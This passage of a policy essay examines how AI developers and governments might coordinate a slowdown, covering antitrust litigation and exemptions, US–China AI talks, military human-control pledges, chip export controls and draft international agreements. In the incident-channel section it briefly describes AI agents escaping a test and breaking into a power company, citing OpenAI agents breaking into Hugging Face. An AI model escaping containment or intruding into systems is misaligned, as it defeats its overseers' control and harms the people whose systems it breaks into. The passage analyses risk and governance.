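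The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement at all, and a remark as short as "Dario is right" may not be enough. The case was still active in November, when a judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). If a few words of public support can bring an executive into court, executives have a reason to stop telling one another that they would slow down, which would make mutual assurance even harder.

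The companies disagree about how much protection from antitrust law they need. Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

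Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, since a freeze would benefit whichever companies are ahead.

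Other lawyers think the companies already have enough freedom to cooperate on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Evan Miller of Vinson & Elkins sees more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Neither view settles whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop AI.

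A government that wanted to let AI developers agree on pace or release dates could start by reassuring them about antitrust law. The Justice Department can review a proposed agreement and say whether it intends to challenge it, though a favorable letter doesn't stop customers from suing. Stanley Woodward, the current head of the department's antitrust division, has invited AI companies to discuss their concerns. The department is also considering new guidance, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A 2014 statement on cybersecurity could serve as a model, but it covers technical information about threats and doesn't necessarily protect an agreement about pace or release dates.

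Holland & Knight mention the National Cooperative Research and Production Act as one partial protection. Companies that register a joint research project under the act pay only ordinary damages, instead of triple damages, if they lose in court, but registering doesn't make a slowdown legal.

Congress could grant a full exemption from antitrust law, as it has for trade unions. To answer Ferguson's objection, it could limit the exemption to pauses that begin when a model fails a published safety test. It could also have an official attend the meetings, forbid the companies to discuss prices or customers, and let the exemption expire unless renewed. The White House has created a need for something like this, because signatories to its accord are expected to meet regularly and set common standards but get no immunity for doing so.

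A government could also order the slowdown. Companies can obey the same legal limit without agreeing on anything with one another, and they may lawfully ask for such a limit. Even the four users who are suing don't object to that, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). An order would also bind a developer whose refusal to join an agreement might have led the others to give up.

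## What governments have tried with one another

A US order to slow down wouldn't bind Chinese developers such as Alibaba or DeepSeek. To slow them too, the US government would need an agreement with China or a way to hold them back against their will. It has tried both, and in November 2026 it did so in the same week.

### Summits and the United Nations

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models, and the governments backed a scientific report on the risks. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

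By the Paris summit in February 2025, the US government worried more about too much caution than about AI developers moving too fast. Vice President J.D. Vance warned there that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (quoted in Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, dealt more with economic development and access to AI.

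None of these summits could penalise anyone, so they didn't change what a government stood to gain by racing. They did produce evidence, independent of the companies, about the danger. Two governments might eventually use it to reach the same estimate of the shared risk, but neither can use it to find out whether the other is slowing down.

The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but exempts national defence and sets no penalties. The UN General Assembly has created a yearly dialogue on AI and, over American objections, a 40-member scientific panel that can publish findings but can't inspect data centres.

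The Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member. Altman and Amodei briefed it on 23 September 2026 and warned that AI could be a risk to everyone, according to the Associated Press. Both men had called for slower development earlier that month, so the diplomats probably learned little about what developers fear. The United States and China can each veto a resolution, so the Council can't penalise either of them. The Council would be more useful if the two countries had already agreed to pause, because they could then use it against a third country that tried to catch up.

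### The US–China incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The current talks began as part of a trade negotiation. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first dialogue in these talks took place in September 2026, during the eighth round of the two countries' economic consultations.

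Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments announced an agreement. According to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua kept using "artificial intelligence". The choice of words would matter if the talks ever produced limits, since a limit on superintelligence would not cover most current AI.

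On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he wanted the US and China to use the next round of talks to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date of the talks as 27 November, but it is unclear whether officials met that day. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for more coordination on AI safety. Neither government has published a shared test or a common finding about risk.

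EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements about the channel don't yet specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A hotline also doesn't help if one side won't answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

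A working channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. Suppose that American AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese power company, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Beijing thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of an accident and a 40 per cent chance of an attack. Washington calls to say it was an accident. If Washington would make that call after 90 per cent of accidents, but also after half of its deliberate attacks, Beijing should raise its estimate of the chance of an accident only to 73 per cent. If Washington would lie after just one attack in ten, the estimate should rise to 93 per cent. The call would be harder to fake if it came with computer logs that the Chinese could check.

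Reporting accidents to one another changes what governments believe about an incident but not what they believe about the race, because a state can report every accident promptly and still develop AI as fast as it can. Shared testing might do more, because an alarming result that both governments had seen for themselves could lead each to raise its estimate of the risk they share.

Meanwhile, American officials said publicly that they intended to stay ahead, which would have given Chinese officials no reason to expect American restraint. When Trump agreed to the channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve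 humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### Humans in military decisions

Bessent also announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't launch major military operations on its own. This goes further than the Biden–Xi understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says more generally that AI must always remain under human control, and makes no specific promise about military operations.

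According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. They would have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much a human must do, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is formally involved in the decision.

Generals have their own reasons for keeping control of their weapons, so both governments may keep this promise without inspections or penalties. Downs and colleagues would call such an agreement shallow. The promise becomes harder to keep if weapons that wait for human approval lose to weapons that don't, and outsiders can't easily tell which kind a country has. The agreement also restricts only how armies use AI, leaving both countries free to build it as fast as before. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to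 do with competition.

### Chip controls as enforcement by a rival

The United States has been much more willing to put restrictions on China than to promise restraint of its own. In October 2022, it restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department said it wanted to keep them out of Chinese weapons programmes, military modernisation and surveillance. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that America should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

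The rules have changed repeatedly since then. Nvidia designed slower chips for the Chinese market, and in 2023 the US government restricted those too. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked and then allowed sales of the H20, another chip made for China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences for the stronger H200 case by case. In November the H200 was still the best chip China could buy. Trump suggested that sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips might follow in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

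Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. On 16 November the Commerce Department tried to stop this by requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

It is hard to establish whether the controls have slowed Chinese developers, because nobody can observe what those developers would have built otherwise. There is some direct evidence that the controls have caused difficulties. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, and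 had gone back to using Nvidia's.

Smugglers also get chips past the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, estimated that they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That is more than the 100,000 in the earlier example of a leading training run. Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. Abiri reports that the performance gap fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. That figure comes from a public ranking of chatbots, which is a better measure of which answers people prefer than of who is nearer to superintelligence. Amodei's estimate of a lead of no more than six to twelve months suggests that the controls haven't produced a long one. Without them the lead might have been shorter, or China might already have been ahead.

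The evidence that China is building substitutes is stronger. In 2025 the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20, although the US had just allowed its sale. Bessent now reports a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200 because China is trying to develop its own chips. He thinks China's chips are probably many years behind, but he has an interest in the policy looking successful.

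Chip controls hurt China whether it races or holds back, so they aren't a penalty for racing. RAND's table can illustrate this. Suppose that A = 10 and B = 2, and that the controls lower China's chance of arriving first by 20 percentage points in every case. If both countries hold back, China's chance is 30 per cent. If only China races, its chance rises to 55 per cent. The extra 25 points are worth 2, the same as before the controls, so China has as much reason to race as it did then. But joint restraint is now worth 4.4 to China instead of 6, so China has less reason to accept a freeze.

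The controls might instead limit how much China can speed up. If racing adds only 10 percentage points to China's chance of winning, it is worth 0.8 to China, less than the loss of 1 from the shared risk. China would therefore hold back if the United States did, but would still race if the United States raced. The controls do nothing to make the United States hold back, because it enforces them while competing itself. A neutral enforcer could restrain both sides.

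The United States could use the controls as a penalty by licensing chips only while China observed a limit on AI development. Suppose access to the chips is worth 3 to China. Losing it would deter racing if inspectors caught violations more than two thirds of the time. But if Chinese factories could supply half that value, the threatened loss would be 1.5, too small to stop the two countries from racing even if inspectors caught every violation. So the longer the United States uses the controls simply to stay ahead, the fewer concessions it may be able to win with them later.

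China can also retaliate. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and defence systems. Observers widely saw this as a response to tighter chip controls. China has suspended the ban until 27 January 2027, roughly when the two countries' trade truce ends, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In Basu's terms, enforcing the chip rules lowers the enforcer's own payoff. Trump put off tougher limits before the summit because he didn't want to "insult China". Bessent complained of delays at the Commerce Department.

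The United States also depends on allies, particularly the Netherlands, where ASML makes chipmaking equipment. The Dutch foreign minister has said that export controls are his country's decision and has opposed an American bill to tighten them, according to Elbalad News' *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

### Two designs for an agreement

Governments haven't yet negotiated limits on AI development, but researchers have drafted some. The most detailed draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has warned about superintelligence for over two decades. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization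 modelled partly on the UN agency for civil aviation.

| | MIRI's draft agreement | International AI Organization |
|---|---|---|
| **When limits apply** | From the start, to any training run above 10²⁴ operations | When a government seeks certification of its rules on civilian AI |
| **Inspections** | Inspectors track chips and check how large sites use them | The agency audits governments, which oversee their own companies |
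| **Penalties** | Sanctions, then sabotage or force as a last resort | Loss of certification, and with it access to members' markets |
| **States that stay out** | Members deny them chips and may act to stop dangerous projects | Members refuse imports made with their AI, and perhaps deny them chips |

MIRI's limit is very low. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times as much computing. Companies could keep using existing models, but the race to build stronger ones would stop until researchers could show that resuming was safe. The draft also requires owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, to keep them at monitored sites. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 16 of these chips would need about five years to reach the limit, so inspectors would have time to catch someone who cheated by combining a few such groups.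 The draft also bans research into better methods, because they could shorten those five years.

The agreement would change the payoffs drastically, at least for smaller countries. The United States and China together could cut off almost any other state's supply of chips. Neither could coerce the other so easily, and a threat to bomb the other's data centres has the same weakness as any threat that might start a nuclear war. Between these two, the agreement would depend mostly on inspections and on each side knowing that if it cheated, the other would resume racing. Scher and colleagues think the plan is technically sufficient but acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist.

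The International AI Organization would ask for less. Countries accept audits of their aviation authorities because their airlines could otherwise be barred from landing abroad, and a similar threat to exports could persuade governments to regulate AI companies. The pressure on non-members would grow as more countries joined, as it did with the ozone treaty's trade restrictions. But customs officers would have to work out which goods had involved uncertified AI, which in a few years might be nearly all of them. The plan also leaves out military AI, so a government could race for military reasons and keep its certificate.

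### Trusting a rival or racing it

Supporters of racing doubt that any inspection would catch a determined cheat in time. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme while bound by a treaty that banned it, and whoever secretly built a superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. They also doubt that China would stop just because America did. Abiri quotes OpenAI's 2025 submission to the US government, which warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Someone who believes this would expect an American slowdown to give China the lead.

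Abiri argues that a country doesn't gain security by dropping its safety rules to go faster. AI capabilities spread within months, so the lead disappears, but dangers such as AI-assisted bioweapons remain. Clear rules also may not slow companies much, because uncertainty about liability already holds them back. If Abiri is right, the gap between first and second place, in RAND's terms, is smaller than racers think. But a six-month lead could still be decisive if AI were rapidly improving itself during those months. And if capabilities spread as easily as Abiri believes, a treaty would soon need more members than the United States and China.

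Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, breaks the argument for racing into four claims: that AI capable of giving one superpower complete dominance is possible, that the United States can build it soon enough, that American dominance would be good, and that racing is the best policy even after rivals react. Someone who gives the first claim an 80 per cent chance and the second a 50 per cent chance should put the chance of dominance at only 40 per cent. Mateusz points out that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger. An advantage that fell short of dominance could leave two heavily armed rivals in a new cold war.

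An American crash programme might also prompt China to start the rival programme it was meant to beat. Mateusz found that, as of early 2025, China's leaders seemed more interested in particular uses of AI than in world domination, and treated AI as one priority among many. That evidence is getting old, and Alibaba now has a roadmap to superintelligence. The evidence also can't establish whether China was never racing or has started because it saw America race.

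How much trust an agreement needs depends on how dangerous the race is. Take the model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, with winning worth 10, losing −10 and disaster −90. If both countries stop, each gets 0. The agreement can fail if the rival secretly builds a superintelligence while the other country keeps its word. A country does better under the agreement than in an open race if the chance of that failure is below these limits:

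| Chance that building superintelligence ends in disaster | The agreement is better if the chance of successful cheating is below |
|---|---|
| 2% | 16% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% |

A country that puts the risk of disaster from AI at 10 per cent should prefer an agreement to none even if the agreement is only slightly more likely to hold than to fail, while a country that puts the risk at 2 per cent needs to be fairly confident in the inspectors. Two people can therefore read the same record of Soviet cheating, agree on how likely China is to cheat, and still disagree about signing because one of them thinks an AI disaster is more likely.
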